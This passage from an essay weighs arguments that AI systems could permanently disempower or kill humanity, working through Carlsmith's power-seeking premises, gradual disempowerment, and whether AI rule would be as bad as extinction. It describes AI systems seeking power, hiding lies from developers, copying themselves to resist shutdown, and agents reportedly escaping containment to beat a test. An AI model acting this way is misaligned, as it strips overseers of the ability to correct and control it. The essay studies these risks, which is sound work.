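Suppose a skeptic gives extinction a 0.1% chance. The table shows the highest probability of permanent loss of control consistent with her forecast.

| If people lose control for good, how likely are they to die out? | Highest consistent chance of permanent loss of control |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11% |
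| 50% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |

A skeptic who thinks extinction would follow loss of control half the time must put the chance of losing control at 0.2% or less. If she thinks extinction would follow only 1% of the time, she can put it as high as 10%. The table gives only upper limits, so her estimate could be lower. She may think both that AI systems will never take control and that they would treat people well if they did.

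The limit is lower if part of her 0.1% covers extinction without loss of control. If she thinks half of it comes from people using AI as a weapon while keeping control of it, only 0.05% is left for extinction after loss of control, and every limit in the table falls by half.

By the same formula, a skeptic who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and loss of control a 10% chance must believe that people would have at least a 99% chance of surviving a loss of control. Greenblatt argues against near-certain extinction but gives people only about a 75% chance of surviving a takeover, so the skeptic would need much stronger reasons for optimism than his.

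### Why the dates must match

A forecast of extinction by 2100 doesn't count a scenario in which people lose control in 2090 and die out in 2300. To use such a forecast in the formula, we need the probability that people die out by 2100, given that they lose control by 2100. The probability that they die out eventually could be much higher.

Suppose a forecaster gives permanent loss of control by 2100 a 10% chance. She thinks that people would then have a 50% chance of dying out within the next 300 years, but she expects only one in fifty of those extinctions to happen before 2100. Her forecast of extinction by 2100 is

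10% × 50% × 2% = 0.1%.

She gives loss of control a 10% chance, fifty times the 0.2% maximum that someone who saw only the 0.1% and the 50% might infer by dividing one by the other. Her forecast of extinction following a loss of control this century is 5%, also fifty times the 0.1% she gives for extinction by 2100.

Published estimates use different periods. The forecasting tournament's question about extinction ended in 2100, while Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, and Christiano's figure for mass death covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. We can't put Greenblatt's 25% into the formula with a tournament forecast unless we know how much of that probability falls before the end of 2100. Without an end date, the probability of extinction would be 100% whether or not people lose control, because humanity will die out some day in any case.

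People's forecasts can also depend on speed. One respondent in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up* gives a single-digit percentage chance that AI suddenly takes over and then quickly kills everyone, but a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

### Which premise does the objection refute?

Suppose the dinner guest's five premises, which together were 59% likely, lead only to permanent loss of control, and a sixth step leads from there to extinction. If she is sure that AI will not kill everyone, she must think the argument fails somewhere, but it may fail only at the sixth step.

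How much her certainty should lower her estimate of loss of control depends on how strong the sixth step seemed to her. Suppose she starts with a 59% chance of loss of control and thinks that extinction could happen in no other way. She then becomes certain that extinction will not happen, without learning why. The new probability of loss of control is

P(L given not E) = P(L) × (1 − P(E given L)) ÷ (1 − P(L) × P(E given L)).

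| Her initial chance of extinction, given loss of control | Her chance of loss of control, once she rules out extinction |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 5% | 58% |

If she agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that extinction was almost certain after a takeover, she would now have to give up nearly all her belief in loss of control. If she instead started by putting that chance at 25%, as Greenblatt does, she would still think loss of control slightly more likely than not.

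The implausibility objection is therefore more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument. Greenblatt could accept that humanity will not go extinct and largely keep his case for expecting an AI takeover, since he expected people to survive one. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it only by giving up their confidence that an AI system in control would kill everyone. They could still keep the earlier steps of their argument, because showing that people would survive a takeover does not show that a takeover is unlikely.

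This calculation applies to a guest who is certain that extinction won't happen but can't explain why. If she instead has a reason, such as that people are too scattered for even an AI system in full control to kill them all, she should lower only the probability of the sixth step and leave loss of control at 59%.

The claim that AI will not kill everyone supports the claim that it will not take control only if an AI system in control probably would kill everyone. A skeptic who denies this because the population is too scattered to kill off needs another reason to think that people will stay in control.

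## How plausible is it that people lose control for good?

Someone who expects people to stay in control needs to find a mistake in the argument that they will lose it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes it easier to look for one by breaking the case for an AI takeover into six premises and giving each a probability. Carlsmith was then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

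His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, using a model of the world. That model represents fairly accurately what would happen if they gained power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

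Each probability in the table assumes that the rows above it are true, so we can multiply them together.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of all rows so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
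| Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the report still gives his 2021 figures for the separate premises.

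The last row is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be. The first five rows together give a 5.4% chance that AI systems take control for good, and none of them requires anyone to die. "Disempowers" here includes extinction, since one way to take power from people is to kill them. But Carlsmith lists many other ways for an AI system to gain power, such as making money, hiring people, winning them over and running automated factories. He thinks it could rely heavily on peaceful means, including selling services that people want. So a skeptic who shows that eight billion people are too scattered to kill has ruled out only one of the many ways AI systems could take control.

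### Where the argument is weakest

Two of the six premises get only 40%, and a skeptic would do well to start there.

One of Carlsmith's premises is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. He thinks it would be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they can also limit its abilities and monitor it. Training it strongly against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, but he regards this as a fairly specific kind of behavior that people will be looking for. However, current methods select systems for how well they perform, without giving developers direct control over the goals the systems end up with.

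The other premise concerns the step from serious damage to total defeat. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of total defeat. An AI system that beats the best individual scientist may still lose to a large organization of scientists who have their own AI tools. It may also need chips, laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. But people could lose control without any one system gaining it. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how people run the world even though no single person runs it. His argument also doesn't require AI to improve suddenly, so expecting slow progress is not enough to refute it.

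The 5% is much less exact than the multiplication makes it look. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warned that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and that the scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

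Some of his doubt in 2021 was about whether the technology would arrive by 2070. Suppose a skeptic is now certain that companies will be able to build APS systems and will have strong reasons to do so. If she keeps his figures for the next three premises, her chance of permanent loss of control is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 10%. That is double his estimate, even though she is no more pessimistic than he was about how the systems will behave.

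The way he divides up the risk may also matter. Several of the skeptical forecasters doubted AI risk because so many things would have to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues instead that listing the steps to catastrophe leads people to estimates that are too low. It proposes asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this takes three successes, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all three is only 51%. The remaining 49% sounds much more worrying than 5%, but it is not a probability of catastrophe, because humanity might survive for a long time without ever reaching that state.

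Carlsmith had tried to guard against this kind of bias by restating the argument with three premises instead of six, and also as a series of reasons why things would turn out well. His estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about 5% in every version. He doubted that this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

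A bolder version of the argument has only four premises. By 2100, people will be able to build an AI system capable of taking control of the world. Somebody will build one because the commercial and military rewards are so large. At least one such system will have goals that its makers did not intend. That system will try to take control, because control helps with almost any goal. If "capable" means that the system would succeed if it tried, these premises imply that people will lose control.

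This version is shorter, but someone defending it has no less to prove. Its definition of "capable" makes the whole question of whether people could defeat the system part of the first claim, whereas Carlsmith treats that question separately and answers it with 40%. Giving each of the four claims a probability of 80% puts loss of control at 41%, while giving each 48% puts it at about 5%, which was Carlsmith's result. The bolder version does make one danger clear. A single system with the wrong goals is enough, so the danger grows as more companies and governments become able to build such systems. The claim about what the system will try to do is more doubtful. People have mixed motives, and most who would find power useful never try to seize it. An AI system might also have motives that hold it back, although nobody can say in advance which ones.

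### Would people correct the problem in time?

The skeptical forecasters expected people to notice dangerous behavior and respond to it. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks the first AI systems to seek power will probably be weak and clumsy, and he calls their failures warning shots. People have sometimes held back from technologies that frightened them. Nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer nuclear power plants, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and there is no human cloning industry. After a bad enough AI disaster, governments might agree to bans that seem impossible today.

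But people can draw the wrong lesson from a warning. If developers punish a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A more capable system is also better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail. So warnings could become rarer as systems become more dangerous, and developers might conclude that they had solved the problem. Others might understand the danger and carry on for profit or advantage, which would pressure careful competitors to do the same. Carlsmith finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

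By Carlsmith's standard, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning shot. His list of worrying behavior included AI systems breaking out of contained environments and getting access to things without permission. But OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to beat a test, not to gain lasting power. People lost control of them in one place for a limited time, and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. The attack is better evidence that AI systems will exceed their limits than that people will be unable to stop them. What developers and governments do next will be better evidence of whether people can stop them.

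### How people could lose control without a takeover

An AI takeover requires systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no system ever sought power.

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. We hardly notice how much depends on this need for people, because no society has ever been without it.

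In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want their money, and they have that money because employers want their work. If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. It would also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that don't apply to software. As wages disappeared, most people would lose their power as customers, and businesses would have less reason to make what they want.

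People might lose control without seeing it coming. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Workers could be better off than ever a few years before employers stop needing them. Afterwards, they might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while they gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food even though the world was richer than it is today.

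Governments would change for a similar reason. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens than those that live on taxes, so they can often ignore them more easily. The profits of AI companies could have the same effect. Even a dictator currently needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbors. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check and make it harder to rebel, which has been people's usual last resort.

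The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas need people to believe them and pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with its believers. This has limited, very imperfectly, how destructive a movement can be. AI systems could create and spread ideas without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example: Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, these became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

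Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose influence over one of these institutions, they become less able to resist losses in the others. If people lost their jobs, for example, they could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. The companies would use their growing wealth to fight this, as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing politicians and public opinion. If the voters won, they would recover economically, but their political position would be weaker, because they would depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on their taxes.

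Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and each owner could have a sensible reason for asking. LeCun's argument that machines have no inborn wish to dominate therefore doesn't answer this concern. A skeptic could argue instead that AI will not replace people so completely. The skeptical forecasters gave reasons of this kind for expecting people to stay in charge for centuries. If they are right, institutions will keep needing people, and gradual disempowerment will never start.

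Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees about a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to their extinction. His figure is far higher than any in the argument about takeover, but it includes extinction, the step many skeptics find hardest to believe. Someone could accept most of the mechanism and still reject Critch's number, because machines that no longer need people might still keep them alive.

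### Would people let it happen?

In the gradual scenario, billions of people lose their work, income and political influence, and nobody stops it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this lack of resistance the scenario's main weakness. He objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop pushes society further in the same direction. In real societies, people who see a change coming often push back.

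Jedlička gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and of the farm laborers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules about AI. The workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, and may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. People can also react to a change before it happens. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they take out their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that the belief that superhuman AI is close could similarly cause an upheaval that changes how AI develops, or stops it before it becomes superhuman. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

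Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice what was happening and organize against it. They argue that resistance works mainly because institutions need the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who has nobody else to do the work, and a mutiny is dangerous to a ruler who has no other army. Once machines can replace both workers and soldiers, popular anger has little effect. The Luddites are not a very encouraging precedent either. They fought employers who still needed workers, yet Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived.

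So people would have to resist while they still had something to withhold, and in the simplified model of wages, many of them would be doing well then. This makes early warnings more valuable. It also gives some support to Jedlička's point about expectations, because resistance may come too late if people wait until they lose their jobs instead of acting on a prediction.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would go the same way. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers, the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has left AI developers comparatively free. If even one large country kept people in charge, the loss of control would not be global. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back will fall behind their competitors, so that the most powerful economies end up being those where people have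 the least say. A country that wanted to keep people in charge would also have to be strong enough to defend itself against neighbors that had not.

Jedlička still does not predict that people will win. He expects some of them to defend AI, because they work for AI companies or have grown attached to AI companions. A failed revolt could strengthen the arrangement it was meant to overthrow, and he accepts that people could still lose control permanently. His criticism is a good reason to doubt any single scenario in which people lose control smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt permanent disempowerment itself, since several of the rougher scenarios he describes could also end that way.

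### Why would people never regain control?

If everyone is dead, nobody needs a further argument that the loss is permanent. If people are alive, somebody does.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three steps that lead to permanent disempowerment. People hand over important decisions to AI systems, then lose real influence, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. For example, a hospital could let software make most of its decisions and lose very little control, because it still has doctors who could take over, managers who could cancel the contract and a rival product it could switch to.

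Arguments for AI risk often give little space to the last step, from losing control to losing it for good. Carlsmith's fifth premise includes the word "permanently", so his 40% combines the chance that AI systems defeat humanity with the chance that humanity then never recovers. Suppose the 40% comes from a 50% chance of defeat and an 80% chance that the defeat is permanent. A reader who accepts the first number but puts the second at 20% would lower the premise from 40% to 10%, and the probability of permanent loss of control from 5.4% to about 1.4%.

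Permanent loss of control is a high bar, because even small chances of recovery add up over time. If people under AI rule had a 0.1% chance each year of regaining control, the chance that they had still not done so after ten thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000. For the loss to be permanent, the yearly chance of recovery has to keep falling, not just be low. If it started at 0.1% but halved every century, people would have about an 82% chance of never regaining control.

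There are several reasons to think the chance would shrink. One is that an AI system with goals of its own would work to keep its power. Carlsmith contrasts this with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. An AI system could keep so many copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every computer to get rid of them. By then, people might depend on those computers for food and electricity. Carlsmith also doubts that a compromise in which people and AI systems shared power would last. Systems with long-term goals would still have a reason to want more power, and living alongside us would give them plenty of opportunities to take it.

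In gradual disempowerment, people would lose the means to regain control even if nobody took those means away. Students do not spend years learning a profession that they expect machines to take over, so after a generation few people might be able to do the work. Laws and financial markets could become too complicated for anyone to follow without help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that anyone who tried to return to human labor would still be at a competitive disadvantage. A government that did so would have to accept being poorer and weaker than its rivals, possibly for a very long time.

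A skeptic might answer that no form of rule has lasted forever. Empires break up, dictators die and revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. But this record covers only human rulers, who grow old and depend on officials who can desert them and on populations they must keep fed. The argument for permanence is that AI rule would have none of these weaknesses.

The history of technology gives better grounds for doubt. Economists say that a technology is locked in when sunk costs and the need to coordinate make it very hard to replace, even if something better exists. Jedlička describes how railways became locked into particular track widths. But the United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and after that political upheaval most of them gave way to a single standard, even though people had built thousands of miles of track to the old widths.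 Lock-in made change expensive but not impossible, so showing that it would be expensive to regain control from AI doesn't show that people could never do it.

People might also regain some power if AI systems became rivals. If several systems ruled the world and went to war, some might seek human allies, who might be able to bargain for a share of power. But people would have little to bargain with if machines already did all the work and all the fighting. A war could then transfer control from one AI system to another while leaving people no better off, just as chimpanzees gain nothing when one country conquers another's forest.

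People would also have to survive until their chance came. Suppose that in each year under AI rule they had a 0.1% chance of regaining control and a 0.1% chance of dying out. They would then be as likely to go extinct as to regain control, however long they waited. So a skeptic who thinks that people would always regain control eventually must also believe that AI systems that no longer need people would keep them alive, or fail to kill them, until then.

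## Is permanent disempowerment as bad as extinction?

An argument that people will live under the permanent rule of AI systems needs a premise that this would be bad, whereas an argument that everyone will die hardly does, because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. Carlsmith supplies this in his sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95%, but he accepts that someone who expected AI systems to create a good future could doubt it. Dung presents a four-premise version of the argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* and writes that its conclusion has "immense moral and prudential significance". A reader could accept all four premises and still wonder how much disempowerment would matter if everyone lived comfortably.

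### Why would extinction be bad?

One answer is that extinction would kill eight billion people, many of them painfully. On this view, the end of the species is bad only because of what happens to the people who die. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out peacefully, nothing terrible would have happened.

Another answer adds the loss of everyone and everything that would have come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only the last 1% of deaths would end human history.

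Whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction depends on why extinction is bad. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering, AI systems that took control peacefully and let people live well would cause little of that harm. If it is bad mainly because of the lost future, disempowerment might be nearly as bad, even if all eight billion people stayed alive.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people will survive and live well under AI rule, but it also describes how much they might lose. About four billion galaxies are close enough for a civilization from Earth to settle. AI systems that cared slightly about people might give them a tiny share and keep the rest. Nobody would be poor by today's standards, but people could never become as capable as the AI systems, because they would not have enough matter to build the necessary computers. They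 would also run out of energy sooner, though only in the very distant future.

If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, people who kept one whole galaxy would have only a four-billionth of the value they could have had. But value may not grow this way. Someone could accept the figure of four billion galaxies and still think the loss fairly small if they believe that friendship, art and science matter most and that one planet has room for plenty of all three.

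### A rough calculation

Let *w* be the weight we give to people now alive, and 1 − *w* the weight we give to humanity's long-term potential. Extinction destroys both, so we can set its badness at 100%. Suppose that disempowerment does a share *d* of the harm that extinction would do to people now alive, and that it forfeits a share *p* of the potential. Then, compared with extinction, its badness is

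*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *p*.

If people now alive would live just as well under AI rule as they would have otherwise, *d* is zero, and only the second part matters.

| Weight on people now alive | 99% of potential lost | 50% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% as bad as extinction | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Two people who agree about everything AI systems will do could therefore disagree by a factor of almost a hundred about how bad the outcome would be.

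The answer also changes if life under AI rule is much better or worse than life today. Suppose we give people now alive a weight of 90% and expect disempowerment to lose half of humanity's potential. If AI systems made people so miserable that they lost 1.5 times as much as they would from extinction (*d* = 1.5), disempowerment would be 40% worse than extinction. But if AI systems cured most diseases, and people gained a fifth as much as they would lose from extinction (*d* = −0.2), disempowerment would be better than humans staying in charge.

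The lost potential should be measured against what people would otherwise have achieved, which may be far less than the best they could do. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. In an example from *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is then worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percentage points of expected value (20% × 10%), whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (80% × 90%).

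MacAskill's example supports the idea that survival alone may preserve little value, but it also makes disempowerment look less bad. If people in charge would have reached 10% of the best feasible future, and disempowered people would reach 5%, disempowerment loses half of the value we would otherwise have had, rather than 95%. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating every future as either a catastrophe or close to the best possible. If that is right, it is more useful to ask how much value a particular kind of disempowerment would lose than whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

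Economists often give later welfare less weight, which has a similar effect to caring mainly about people now alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests one way to measure human welfare after an AI takeover:

∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*(*t*)) *M*(*t*) *dt*, from *t* = 0 onward.

Here *C* is consumption, *u* is the well-being people get from it, *M* is the probability that humanity is still alive, and *ρ* is the rate at which the formula discounts later welfare. If *ρ* is 1% a year and both well-being and survival stay constant, the first century accounts for 63% of the total and everything after the first thousand years for less than 0.01%, so distant galaxies would hardly matter. The formula has no term for who makes the decisions, so a comfortable population under AI rule scores as well as an equally comfortable one that governs itself.

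Permanent disempowerment could deserve more attention than extinction even if it were much less bad. A skeptic might give extinction a 0.1% chance and loss of control a 10% chance. If she thinks extinction would happen only after a loss of control, that leaves a 9.9% chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction. Disempowerment would then account for as much expected harm as extinction even if she thought it only about a hundredth as bad.

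### What kind of life would people have?

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They dominate people if they have illegitimate power over them. They incapacitate people if they undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, make friends or build a meaningful life. They disenfranchise humanity if they decide how civilization develops and people have no influence over it. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each would be, though he observes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

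| Life under AI rule | What people lose, in Bales's terms | Main reason to think it very bad |
|---|---|---|
| People govern themselves on Earth, but AI systems control everything beyond it | Influence over civilization as a whole | Humanity forfeits most of its long-term potential |
| AI systems look after people well and make all the important decisions | Influence over civilization, and perhaps freedom from domination | People cannot correct the systems' mistakes or protect themselves if the systems change |
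| AI systems reshape people's desires, culture or bodies for their own ends | Influence over civilization and freedom from domination | People survive, but much of what they cared about may not |
| AI systems exploit people or take what they need to live | All three | People suffer, perhaps for a very long time |

The argument from lost potential applies to all four kinds of life, but it is nearly the only strong argument against self-government on Earth. People who give priority to those alive today have little reason to fear that outcome, and might greatly prefer it to a small chance of dying. They have much more reason to fear a world in which AI systems reshape or exploit people. But for people who want humanity to reach the stars, even complete freedom on Earth could be nearly as bad as extinction.

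Permanent disempowerment is harder to judge if AI systems look after people well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to let AI systems decide if they had the right goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

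If people could never regain control, their future would depend on whether the AI systems in charge understood what is good for people and corrected that understanding as they learned more. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this as the crucial question after a takeover. A mistake that a democracy could correct at the next election could then become permanent.

### Are most people powerless already?

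Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization. Their votes almost never decide an election, and many cannot vote. Yet most people fall in love, raise children and do not think of their lives as ruined. *Levels of Doom* notes that many people feel both disempowered and fine, and may therefore see little difference between a good future and a disempowered one.

This is a good reason to think that people could be happy under AI rule, but a weaker reason to think that they would be safe, because people who lack influence today still live among institutions that need them and under human leaders. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that citizens become a liability to the state once it no longer needs them, and that governments that restrict citizens' freedom may then have an advantage over those that don't.

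Bales also argues that humanity is safer from extinction because people who care about its survival make many of the decisions that affect it. If AI systems without that concern made these decisions instead, humanity would lose this safeguard, even if nobody's daily life changed at first.

Some philosophers also object to living at another's mercy, however kindly the other behaves. A slave whose master treats him well is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. Bales cites an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow that we should want to avoid this kind of domination by AI systems even if they never used their power. If Sparrow is right, something is wrong with AI rule even when people govern themselves on Earth and are content. But this doesn't show that AI rule would be nearly as bad as death, and many people would rather depend on someone's goodwill than die.

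### Does every generation lose control?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that losing control to AI is a special kind of loss. In *ai fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures can differ enormously, that they change at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that this speed will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our human descendants may soon have values we would hate, perhaps within our lifetimes, and they would be more powerful than we are. We could hope to retire to the margins of their world and live off our investments, but Hanson does not think even that is assured.

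*AI is Acceleration* extends this to machines. Descendants have always become strong enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors, and have always adopted different values whether or not their ancestors approved. Parents have made great sacrifices for them anyway. Hanson expects the same of AI systems, which he says will "literally be descended from us", and points out that ancestors could stop this only by gaining unprecedented power over their descendants.

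One reader replied that Hanson had neglected an important difference, since all humans die in the AI story. This is a strong reply if the danger is extinction, but it doesn't help if the danger is that people survive in comfort while AI systems run the world, because that is very close to the retirement Hanson describes. His view is therefore a bigger problem for someone who restates the risk as disempowerment than for someone who warns that everyone will die.

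Another reply is that when one human generation loses power, another gains it, but under permanent AI rule no later human generation would gain power. Hanson can answer that the AI systems are the next generation, so the dispute is about whether they are enough like us for their success to count as ours. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge that fearing AI systems more than future humans is arbitrary favoritism toward our own group if the AI systems are no more likely to commit mass murder or create a worthless future.

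In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which Hanson's opponent suggests that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less than their other values. Hanson replies that ancient people did not care much about happiness. If he is right, human values have no fixed core that would make our human descendants reliably better heirs than machines.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case proves too much, because we would have to fear our own descendants just as much as AI. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after training, he thinks, nobody can predict what humans will want after centuries of cultural change either. A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's design will ruin it, but changes by engineers who want it to run may not. Similarly, people who value joy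 can deliberately raise children who value it too. This is a reason to guide cultural change, but it doesn't show that people have guided it well so far.

Even if human values would drift just as far without AI, people need not welcome either change. *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* observes that earlier humans would not endorse the loss of their values in a purely human future. Hanson's comparison may therefore show that value drift among humans is also a problem, not that drift caused by AI is acceptable. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible, but he thinks it identifies a real discomfort with trying to control what everyone after us will value.

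### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Some people go further than Hanson and welcome successors. Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding them. In *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. Daniel Faggella, who has interviewed both Sutton and Hanson on his podcast The Trajectory, asks which kinds of AI would be a "worthy successor", which implies that some would not be.

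If AI systems would create most of the value that people could have created, extinction and disempowerment both lose much less value. But extinction still kills everyone now alive, so disempowerment becomes less bad *relative to* extinction. Suppose people now alive get a weight of 10% and humanity's long-term potential gets the other 90%, and survivors under AI rule live well but achieve almost none of that potential. If the AI civilization is worthless, disempowerment is 90% as bad as extinction. If the AI civilization achieves 90% of the lost potential, extinction loses 19 points out of 100 (10 for the people it kills and 9 for lost potential), while disempowerment loses only the 9, which makes it less than half as bad.

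The case for successors depends partly on whether they would have experiences. Many people would see little value in a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing. Hanson concedes in *AI is Acceleration* that we know little about which physical systems are conscious, though he suspects that joy is common among minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a machine could feel joy if people carefully built it to, but that AI systems trained as they are now probably would not. Even someone who agrees with Hanson about this and would welcome such successors may object to AI systems taking over without people's consent.

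### Colonized peoples and animals

Colonial rule is the closest human example of a whole people losing control of its future. Many colonized peoples fought for independence, and few would have stopped if the colonial government had offered better hospitals. This suggests that people can value self-government in itself, which is a reason to object to AI systems that look after people well but make all decisions for them. It does not support the argument about galaxies, since these peoples wanted to govern the places where they already lived. Colonial rulers also often claimed to know what was good for their subjects, so we should be wary of a similar claim from an AI system that nobody can remove.

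The history of cruelty under colonial rule is less informative about how AI systems would treat us. Conquerors often treated people badly because they wanted their labor, land or minerals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI system would have no use for people, and so would lack this reason to mistreat them. The argument applies only to very advanced systems, and only to labor, since people would still be living on land that an AI system might want. Bales describes an intermediate stage at which AI systems have power over people but can still gain from their work. Exploitation is most likely then. Colonized peoples could also regain their independence, and many did, so their history is evidence about losing control but not about losing it permanently.

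The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions the comparison between humans facing AI and species that humans have threatened, but adds that a loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. It draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

Even the animals that people keep alive have had very different fates. Billions of chickens spend short lives in crowded sheds, while many pet dogs live better than their wild ancestors did. How a powerless species fares depends on what the powerful one wants, but we can't infer from these examples what AI systems would want. Extinction need not be the worst outcome, because people could survive in large numbers and still live as miserably as factory-farmed chickens, in which case survival might be worse than death.

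Dogs are a better comparison for comfortable disempowerment. In a comment on Hanson's essay, a reader quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who defines domestication as control over an animal's reproduction. People have bred most dogs to be meek and friendly, and a dog that attacks someone may be killed before it can breed. Boudry uses this to argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. If AI systems decided which people had children, people would be domesticated. After a few hundred generations, people might be perfectly content, but their contentment would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because the AI systems would have selected them for it.

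## Does restating the risk as disempowerment answer the objection or change the subject?

Suppose the dinner guest says that eight billion people are too scattered to kill, and her host answers that they could still lose control of their future for good. She may feel cheated, because a minute ago he was telling her that everyone would die. He may think she is being unfair too, because she has refuted only the most extreme version of his argument and is acting as if she had refuted all of it. Either complaint could be fair, depending on what the host first claimed and what he does next.

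### The skeptics' charge

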